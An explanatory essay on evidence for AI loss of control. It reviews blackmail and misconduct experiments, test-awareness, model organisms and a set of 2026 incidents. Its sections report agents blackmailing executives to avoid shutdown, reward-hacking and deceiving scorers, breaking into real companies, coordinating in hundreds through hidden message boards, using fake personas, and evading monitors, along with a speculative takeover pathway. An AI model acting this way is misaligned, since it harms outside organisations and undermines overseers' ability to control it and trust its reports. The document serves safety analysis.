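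Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on food. It causes cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison then attached to the DNA of liver cells and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. This showed, without experiments on people, that rats were a better guide than mice to the poison's effect on humans.

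The method has limits even when it works. According to Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, it supports the conclusion that a poison causes cancer in humans as long as some humans have the mechanism intact. A doctor can learn from this that the poison is dangerous and why, but not how many people will fall ill. Russo also objects that several mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so two cases with matching statistics may have different causes.

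Khosrowi's objection matters more for AI. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and had already developed cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether the exposure was the cause. Predicting the effect of something that has never happened in the target population is harder. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and officials want to try them in another, where people might use them as fishing nets. Until someone hands out nets there, no statistics from that country can show what people will do with them. Officials could still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people how they would use a net, though some might give whatever answer they think will get them one.

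A forecast of a catastrophic AI failure is of this harder kind. In one version, training gives a system a bad aim, and the system notices an opportunity, acts on it, gets past the people and programs guarding against it, and causes vast harm. Testers can study the early steps. But if a system behaves differently when its options are real, the difference is most likely to appear when it has a real chance of taking over, which testers can't safely observe. They can do the equivalent of testing the mosquitoes, for instance by checking whether the system switches off a monitor in a sandbox. Asking the system what it would do with real power is less useful, because a system with bad aims has a reason to lie.

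### Lab mice and model organisms

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky describes the "lab mice problem". When he wrote the essay, AI systems were not capable enough to deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the way that worried him, so safety researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. He expected the problem to be temporary, but feared that by the time suitable systems existed, companies would be rapidly copying them and using them for everything. Models that deceive people in tests now exist, so researchers at least have better test subjects.

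Researchers can deliberately give an AI system a flaw in order to study it, instead of waiting for one to appear. Such a system is called a "model organism". Karnofsky suggested training a coding system to write programs that look harmless but do something unexpected, rewarding the system when human reviewers miss the trick and penalising it when they notice. The research variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that attacked the simulated Hugging Face is also a model organism, since Anthropic had trained it on tasks that encourage reward hacking.

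A model organism is good for finding out what a flaw leads to, because researchers can compare it with an otherwise identical system. It can also help them check whether a repair has removed a flaw or only taught the system to hide it. If they planted the deception themselves, with a known trigger, they can try the trigger again after the repair. That is a fairer test than waiting to see whether anything looks wrong, though the system might have learned to hide the deception from this test too.

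It is much harder to learn from a model organism how often the flaw would arise by itself. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that this happened less than 1% of the time in new environments, but further training against it did not eliminate it. They also note that ordinary training may contain nothing like this series of tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead models to rewrite their reward functions.

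### What 19 studies add up to

Uuk and colleagues assessed this experiment along with 18 others. They used three kinds of validity to rate the evidence for each of eight properties that writers on the subject consider important for loss of control. Construct validity is how well a study measures what it sets out to measure. A model that recognises a public test question, for example, may have memorised it without any wider understanding of its own situation. Content validity is how fully a study covers a property. External validity is how well a result holds outside the conditions of the study.

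Three of the researchers rated each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each kind of validity, and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" makes a study "speculative". Two or three "reasonable" ratings make the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found evidence against it. Anything else is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". They then combined the studies of each property:

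| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that gave good results only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
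| Reward hacking | Exploiting a badly specified reward | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using the knowledge | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

(The counts add up to 25 because some studies cover several properties.) The overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence. Uuk and colleagues stress that it is not an estimate of probability.

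No study reached high external validity. Of the 25 ratings, 24 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues think that responsible researchers may be unable to do better for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication, for example, would closely resemble the accident itself, because the system would have to copy itself onto outside servers, find the money to keep running and evade the people trying to stop it. The evidence may therefore be weak because stronger tests would be unsafe, not because systems lack the ability.

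That ceiling can't fully explain the weak verdicts. Under the scoring rules, a study can earn the strongest verdict with "reasonable" ratings for construct and content validity alone. One study did, and it found evidence against situational awareness. Six other ratings needed just one more "reasonable", which they could have earned by covering the property better. Researchers could often do that without endangering anyone, for instance by testing persuasion on more kinds of people.

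The review's authors acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. Stricter raters would call most of the properties speculative, while more generous ones might call agency and strategic deception highly plausible. The studies cover only models available up to mid-2025. The rating for situational awareness may be the most out of date, since Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

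### The blackmail experiments

A failure can be easy to reproduce and still have an uncertain cause. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), one of the 19 studies, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models as email agents at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Without being asked to, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

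Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. In an ordinary office, an agent could argue its case to another manager or hand over its work. The 96% blackmail rate was measured where the model had only one way to meet its goal, so it can't tell us how often a model would choose blackmail if it had several.

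The forced choice also obscures the cause. Uuk and colleagues note that the models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the company rather than about their own survival. They may have been solving the problem in front of them by the only available means, or following the cues of a story that plainly set up the affair to be used. The difference matters because a model that acts to keep itself running could be dangerous whenever someone tries to shut it down, while one that follows dramatic cues would be dangerous mainly in situations that resemble such a story. Uuk and colleagues accordingly rate the study's construct validity as "reasonable" for evidence of agency but only "proceed with caution" for evidence of self-preservation.

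Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test. The natural explanation is that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is evaluating it, in which case tests understate the danger. Because the runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups, something else could also explain the difference. For example, when the model read the emails more carefully, it may have been more likely to notice both how artificial they were and what was wrong with blackmail. To find out whether the belief itself changed the behaviour, researchers would have to vary the signs of a test and keep everything else the same.

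### What newer models do

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 scenarios "highly synthetic and contrived" and replaces them with 35 new ones that leave out the earlier study's urgent deadlines. In each, a model works in one of seven industries and has two or three routine tasks. While reading its emails and documents, the model comes across a threat to itself or its goals, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity for misconduct. Zhang and colleagues ran every scenario 25 times on each of ten models, and then took away the threat, the opportunity or both.

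The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved:

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
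| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The scenarios are new, so these rates can't show how much any model has improved on the 2025 results. Another AI model judged the runs. It agreed fairly well with a human expert on a sample of 105 but sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, so differences of a fraction of a percentage point mean little.

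Self-protection can explain only a small part of Grok 4.20's misconduct, since it misbehaved in 31.2% of runs with no threat to the model, compared with 36.3% with one. GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved slightly more often without the threat. Self-protection is a better explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's misconduct, which fell from 7.0% of runs to 1.9% when the threat was removed. The same kind of failure seems to have different causes in different models, so a repair that works for one may not work for another.

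Zhang and colleagues find that misconduct falls as models get larger and newer. The rate fell from 12.5% to 4.2% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% to 0.2% between the two Claude models. The evidence on size comes from the three GPT-5.4 models. Google's models don't fit the pattern, because Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved more often than the less capable Gemini 3 Flash.

### Whether staged scenes exaggerate the danger

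Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. The psychologist Herb Terrace had his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated request for an orange. Terrace then reviewed video recordings of Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

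"Lessons from a Chimp" argues that research on AI scheming has faults similar to those of 1970s research on ape language: it leans on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its findings in exaggerated terms. The paper accepts one study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat at chess by rewriting the board in 74% of games. But that study also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, when the model might just have played badly.

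Missing controls are the most serious fault for anyone trying to identify a cause. In many scenarios, a model gets an instruction to pursue one goal at all costs and then a reason to pursue another. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as instructing the model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over its own shutdown, conflicting instructions are enough to explain both, without assuming a desire to survive. This applies Steel's method on a small scale, because it compares two cases at the point where the rival explanations differ.

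Even that result would not make the shutdown case harmless, because real organisations often give conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone offstage. But unlike an actor with a prop gun, an agent that plays a blackmailer with a working email account sends a real threat. Role-play can therefore still do damage, though it may need a different fix from a settled aim.

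Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, also holds that contrived scenarios overstate the danger. He makes a broader case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, and in its subtitle he calls such intelligence an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". His scepticism applies more to a takeover by a single all-capable machine than to narrower failures, since an agent doesn't have to be good at everything to break into a company's network.

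The objections about staging are strong against anyone who quotes a laboratory rate as a forecast, but weaker against the *AM-Bench* results, which include the missing controls. When Zhang and colleagues removed both threat and opportunity, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs, so random error can't account for rates of 30% or 60%.

### Whether models that recognise tests hide it

Other critics think tests understate the danger, because models can tell when someone is testing them. Suppose a model blackmails people at the rates Lynch and colleagues found, 55.1% when it thinks the situation is real and 6.5% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 30.8%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 11.4%, even though it blackmails people as often as before when it thinks the situation is real.

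Newer models may therefore do better partly because they are better at spotting tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to make their test harder to spot by having models discover the threat and the opportunity from ordinary work materials. That may not be enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Apollo Research had trouble testing a Claude 4.6 model that kept remarking on its tests. The near-zero rate may reflect good aims, an ability to recognize tests, or both.

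One remedy is to discard every run in which a model shows that it has noticed the test. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that do this. One AI model checks each environment for realism, and another searches the private notes from each run for signs that the model recognised the test. The researchers concede that a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

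Discarding runs also assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In the September 2026 capture-the-flag test, the models reasoned in every severely harmful run as though the situation were fake in some way, so discarding such runs could have removed all the severe harm from the results. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the harm, since the models may have held it just as often when they behaved well. It would be better to report separate rates of harm for runs with and without signs of recognition. If the two rates are close, recognition probably matters little, but if they are far apart, neither is a safe estimate of behaviour in the world.

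### Incompetence and bad aims

Whether a failure will persist in more powerful systems depends on whether it comes from a lack of skill or a bad goal. An agent might delete a company's files because it misread an instruction, or because it wanted to hide a mistake. The company loses the same files either way. A more capable agent would probably not misread the instruction, but it might hide the mistake more successfully.

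An equation that Khosrowi uses for social policy makes the difference clear. It gives the effect of changing one thing, X, on an outcome, Y:

effect of X on Y = β + γW

In Khosrowi's example, X is a reduction in class size, Y is how well pupils do, and W is the quality of their teachers. If γ is positive, smaller classes help more where the teachers are better. But γ can differ between places, and even change sign. Khosrowi suggests that supplementary lessons, for example, might help pupils in one place and stigmatise them in another.

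Suppose an opportunity for misconduct raises the chance that an AI system does harm, by an amount that depends on the system's capability. If the harm comes from misunderstanding, this effect shrinks as systems improve. If it comes from a bad aim, the effect may stay the same or grow. As an invented example, let the effect be 0.3 at zero capability and either fall or rise by 0.05 with each unit of capability. At a capability of 1, the effect is 0.25 if it falls and 0.35 if it rises, a difference that a small test might not detect. At a capability of 6, it is zero if it falls and 0.6 if it rises.

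*AM-Bench* tries to distinguish failures of values from failures of understanding. The judge checks whether a model's written reasoning shows that it noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that using it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Misconduct with all four suggests a failure of values. If any are missing, the model may not have understood what it was doing, or it may have understood without writing it down. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but showed all four in only about 30%. If both figures cover the same runs, at least 45% of its misconduct lacked one or more of the four, and a more capable model might avoid some of that misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed all four in 99.8% of responses and almost never misbehaved, so fully understanding a situation doesn't by itself lead a model to exploit it.

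The cause of some failures is easier to identify. In a scenario from *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, a user dictates the exact text of an email and tells an agent to send it unchanged, but the agent sends a softened version without saying so. The agent can easily copy text, so lack of skill is a poor explanation. The harm is trivial, but an agent that overrides a clear instruction and conceals having done so may be a better guide to the feared failure than one that destroys a database by accident.

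### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower while a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Managers had taken the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that this rate was a misleading guide to the risk of a major accident.

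Most minor injuries come from things like falls and strains, which have little to do with overfilled towers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant records 96 such injuries and four small fuel releases in a year. A campaign for handrails and better boots halves the injuries to 48, while neglected maintenance doubles the releases to eight. The total falls from 100 to 56, even though an explosion has become more likely.

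Texas City did have small failures that shared the cause of the large one. The same vent stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high in most of the unit's earlier start-ups. Those events were a much better warning than the injury rate.

AI developers could make the same mistake if they combined all misbehaviour into one score. A large fall in misread instructions and botched tasks could hide a rise in attempts to switch off a monitor. Refinery engineers know why an overfilled tower is dangerous, but nobody understands as well which test failures lead towards a catastrophe. Attempts to disable oversight are a sensible place to start, because almost any sudden takeover would require a system to get past its overseers.

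## Tests in 2026 whose failures reached real systems

At Texas City, the small failures and the explosion happened on the same equipment. AI developers, by contrast, try to keep test failures away from systems where they could do real harm. But in July 2026, three organisations discovered that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real companies and people.

### What happened

The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI used to measure how well its models can break into software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first internet access in this incident to 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform that Anthropic later simulated in its September experiments. They ran code on 41 of the processes that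 serve its datasets, collected login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI then let three outsiders spend six days on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count about 1,200 agents that found a way to leave each other messages. In less than a week the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

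Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Within about four hours they had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents, most of those that attacked Hugging Face, broke into the company to learn how the scorer worked.

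OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

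OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises built by another firm. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The four incidents took place over seven runs.

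The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created several fake people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to.

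| Tester | Test | Safeguards removed | Real harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, in sandboxes meant to be cut off from the internet | Classifiers, product instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Intrusion into Hugging Face, with loss of credentials, some internal data and private code | 9 days from the start of the intrusion until OpenAI linked it to its agents |
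| Anthropic | Capture-the-flag exercises wrongly left connected to the internet | Classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse | Intrusions into several organisations, some user data copied or deleted, and a malicious package on 15 systems | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and about 7 for the fourth |
| AISI | Simulated network, with internet access allowed | Classifiers | None found | Up to 3 days |

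Anthropic's models had kept their safety training, which teaches them to refuse some harmful requests. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July hadn't noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the review. AISI was much quicker, stopping every run within an hour of its alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.

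### How Anthropic changed its reading

In July, Anthropic called its incidents “closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure”. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. The models had been told they were offline, so they had some reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also reassured that the newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified its target as real.

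Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) put much more of the blame on the models. Anthropic now thought they had shown biased reasoning, by reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, by still trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

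The new reading came largely from experiments on the records of the incidents. Researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly affected what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

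That result helps explain the September simulations, in which Mythos 5 did severe harm while treating its surroundings as fake. In the real incident, Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as fake despite good evidence that they were real. This favours the explanation that it will accept almost any interpretation of its situation that lets it finish a task. The incident is only one case, though a long and well-studied one.

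Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed its decisions, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record of a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, with nearly all of those actions limited to reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. A clearer statement of what the exercise covered might therefore have prevented this incident, but more realistic surroundings would not have.

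The replays also made the research model's behavior much less reassuring to Anthropic. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped its attack, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome, which had seemed to show that newer models stop when they should, may have been luck.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training, but it regrets one decision. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with extra tasks that, for example, reward a model for accepting that a job is impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable. In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. That copy scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.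 This comparison is better evidence about cause than the incidents are, because the two models had the same starting point.

The simulated re-runs also suggest improvement, with severe harm in about 80% of runs for Mythos 5 and about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Replays of the real incidents gave mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing the malicious package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in 100%. But at a key point in the research model's attack, Opus 5 almost never held back.

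Anthropic doubts that either set of results generalises well. In the simulations, a model that decides its surroundings are fake is correct. In the replays, each model takes over after another model's long series of actions and usually gets only one turn. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models are better trained or more aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the fall from 80% to 30% might not carry over to a real network.

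### Four runs in 100,000

Anthropic's first review found six runs with an intrusion among 141,006, which gives

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.000043

or about 4 in 100,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000. It would be easy to treat this as the chance that an agent attacks an outsider, and to multiply it by the number of agents at work in the world.

But the runs were not independent, because four of the six were repeats of one exercise in which Opus 4.7 mistook the same company for its target. Counting those four as one event leaves three events, or about 2 in 100,000, with a range of 0.4 to 6.2 in 100,000.

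The rate also depends on a mistake in the set-up. An agent can attack an outsider only if it has a way to reach one, so

P(attack) = P(open connection) × P(attack | open connection)

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. In many of them, the model may have had no reason to use that access because it could solve the exercise as intended. As a hypothetical example, if only 600 runs had both an open connection and an exercise the model couldn't solve, the rate of attacks in those runs would be 1%. With only 60 such runs, it would be 10%. Closing the connection would bring the overall rate of attacks from this source close to zero without making the models any more careful.

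The count was also incomplete. The first search missed a set of transcripts that turned out to have internet access, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The choice of what to count changes the rate enormously:

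| Events | Searched | Events per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs in Anthropic's first review | 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| 3 separate incidents in the same review | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| 7 runs in Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 0.0015 |
| 9 runs of Mythos 5 at AISI | 43 runs | About 21,000 |

The highest figure is about 14 million times the lowest, but neither is a mistake. AISI gave agents a hard task, an open connection and no instruction to leave outsiders alone, while most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts probably involved none of these conditions. Forecasting attacks in ordinary use would require knowing how often agents face conditions like AISI's.

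Other organisations' records don't show how often AI agents hack outsiders. METR (2026) found no evidence of such attacks in an initial scan of its own evaluations, which might mean that they are rare or that METR's tests seldom create the conditions for them. Public counts include only the attacks that somebody has found and disclosed. For example, in September, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to a previously undisclosed attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a registry of software written in the Ruby language.

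### How much of the blame belongs to the tests

Some observers think the main fault lay with the people who ran the tests. In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig complains that news coverage exaggerates the models' independence and hides the role of the people who trained and tested them. Developers train agents to be persistent and resourceful, and the same qualities make them good hackers. OpenAI had trained its main model in this incident to be unusually persistent, then gave it tasks that may have had no solution.

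OpenAI's figures support part of this criticism. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These make up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Impossibility might not fully explain the link. Agents also joined the board more often when they had longer to work, and they probably spend longer on hard tasks. Still, removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble. The set-up was even more clearly at fault in the case of the early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do that didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended.

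A faulty test can't explain everything, however. AISI had also misworded the task in some runs, so that it appeared to agents to have no permitted solution, but agents took unauthorised action even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. And most human security experts who got stuck on a training exercise would not invent colleagues to deceive a stranger. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this “genie behavior”, which suggests the folk-tale spirits who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. On that reading, the set-up and the model are both at fault, because badly worded instructions do harm only if the model disregards what was meant.

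OpenAI accepts that its models misbehaved but calls the circumstances an “outlier scenario”, in which impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents coincided. It adds that its products have protections that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with a normal product's software and instructions. In the runs that OpenAI checked, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

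A hundredfold reduction is large, but it would still leave seven attackers out of 700 if it applied to each agent equally. With so few attackers, the message board might never have grown, so the actual reduction could be greater. It could also be smaller if agents encouraged each other. The circumstances in July may have been unusual, but it is harder to accept that the scenario was an outlier. OpenAI's own review of the main model's training found that the model had already been probing its surroundings for forbidden routes, and did so more often as training went on because this sometimes earned a reward.

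Anthropic checked which of its protections would have caught its first three incidents. Its classifiers would have stopped all three, though they do so by blocking almost any hacking exercise. A system that reviews each action in Anthropic's coding product would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the research model. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when researchers hid the model's reasoning.

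So the same fault can defeat both the model's judgement and a safeguard that relies on the model's account of itself. Even product safeguards that work perfectly don't help much with a failure inside the developer's own laboratory. Developers switch many of them off for tests like these, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant to become a product.

### What Cotra meant by “more than 50%”

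Other observers saw the attack on Hugging Face as a warning of something much worse. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls it a “warning shot” and concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. Ajeya Cotra wrote that the attack felt “more than 50% of the way” to a complete takeover by AI, a remark that reached a wider audience through Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

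Cotra made the remark in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on her own newsletter the same week she and her fellow investigators published their findings. She says the post gives her personal view and doesn't represent her employer or the other investigators. On 30 August she added a longer explanation after readers asked what she meant.

The figure measures distance, not probability. Cotra starts from the cases of reward hacking that were public six months earlier, in which a single agent would typically edit a test so that its code passed, or open a file of answers. The endpoint is a takeover that begins with the AI company itself. She places the July incident more than halfway to that endpoint because of the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how much they tried to deceive the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to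 get information for the group.

Cotra then suggests that another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to do this within six months. The group could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of future AI development, and governments might by then depend on AI systems.

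People who agree with her about where the incident falls could still hold almost any view about the probability of a takeover. Suppose four more steps are needed. If each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence about the first step but hardly any about the later ones.

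The biggest gap is between fooling a scorer and fooling people. The agents found a way to run one command while the record showed another, and investigators saw signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the faked records the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. Cotra replies in effect that the same techniques would also mislead a human reader, and that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had wanted to fool human investigators. Her reply concerns capability, but a takeover of the kind she describes would also require a propensity to hide from people for months, which the agents did not show in July.

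The agents' motives are uncertain. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts covering one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they found no important undisclosed gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity, so they couldn't change its circumstances and see what it did. The commenter also pointed out that they had used AI to analyse the transcripts, including a model that had taken part in the attack. If the agents were hiding their aims from people, this method might have missed it.

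### What limited the harm

The three cases are very strong evidence that agents can deceive strangers or work together by the hundred without anyone asking them to, which people could doubt before July. AISI describes the behaviour in its own test as “possible, sustained, and new”. The OpenAI case matters most for the kind of catastrophe in which many agents take over together. One suggested defence was to deny AI systems any unmonitored way of coordinating, and separate sandboxes were not enough to prevent such coordination.

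The cases are much weaker as evidence about rates. AISI's nine failures in 43 runs of Mythos 5 were not all independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The agents at OpenAI influenced each other even more. Of the 533 that were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. A forecaster should treat this as one event that spread between agents, not as 700 independent decisions to attack a company. Nobody knows how many similar message boards would die out after a few posts, although Cotra mentions one that started five hours earlier and didn't take off.

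Anthropic's incidents are the most useful for learning about causes because its researchers could replay them and change one thing at a time. The other two cases suggest that impossible or badly specified tasks contribute to failures, but neither includes a comparable experiment.

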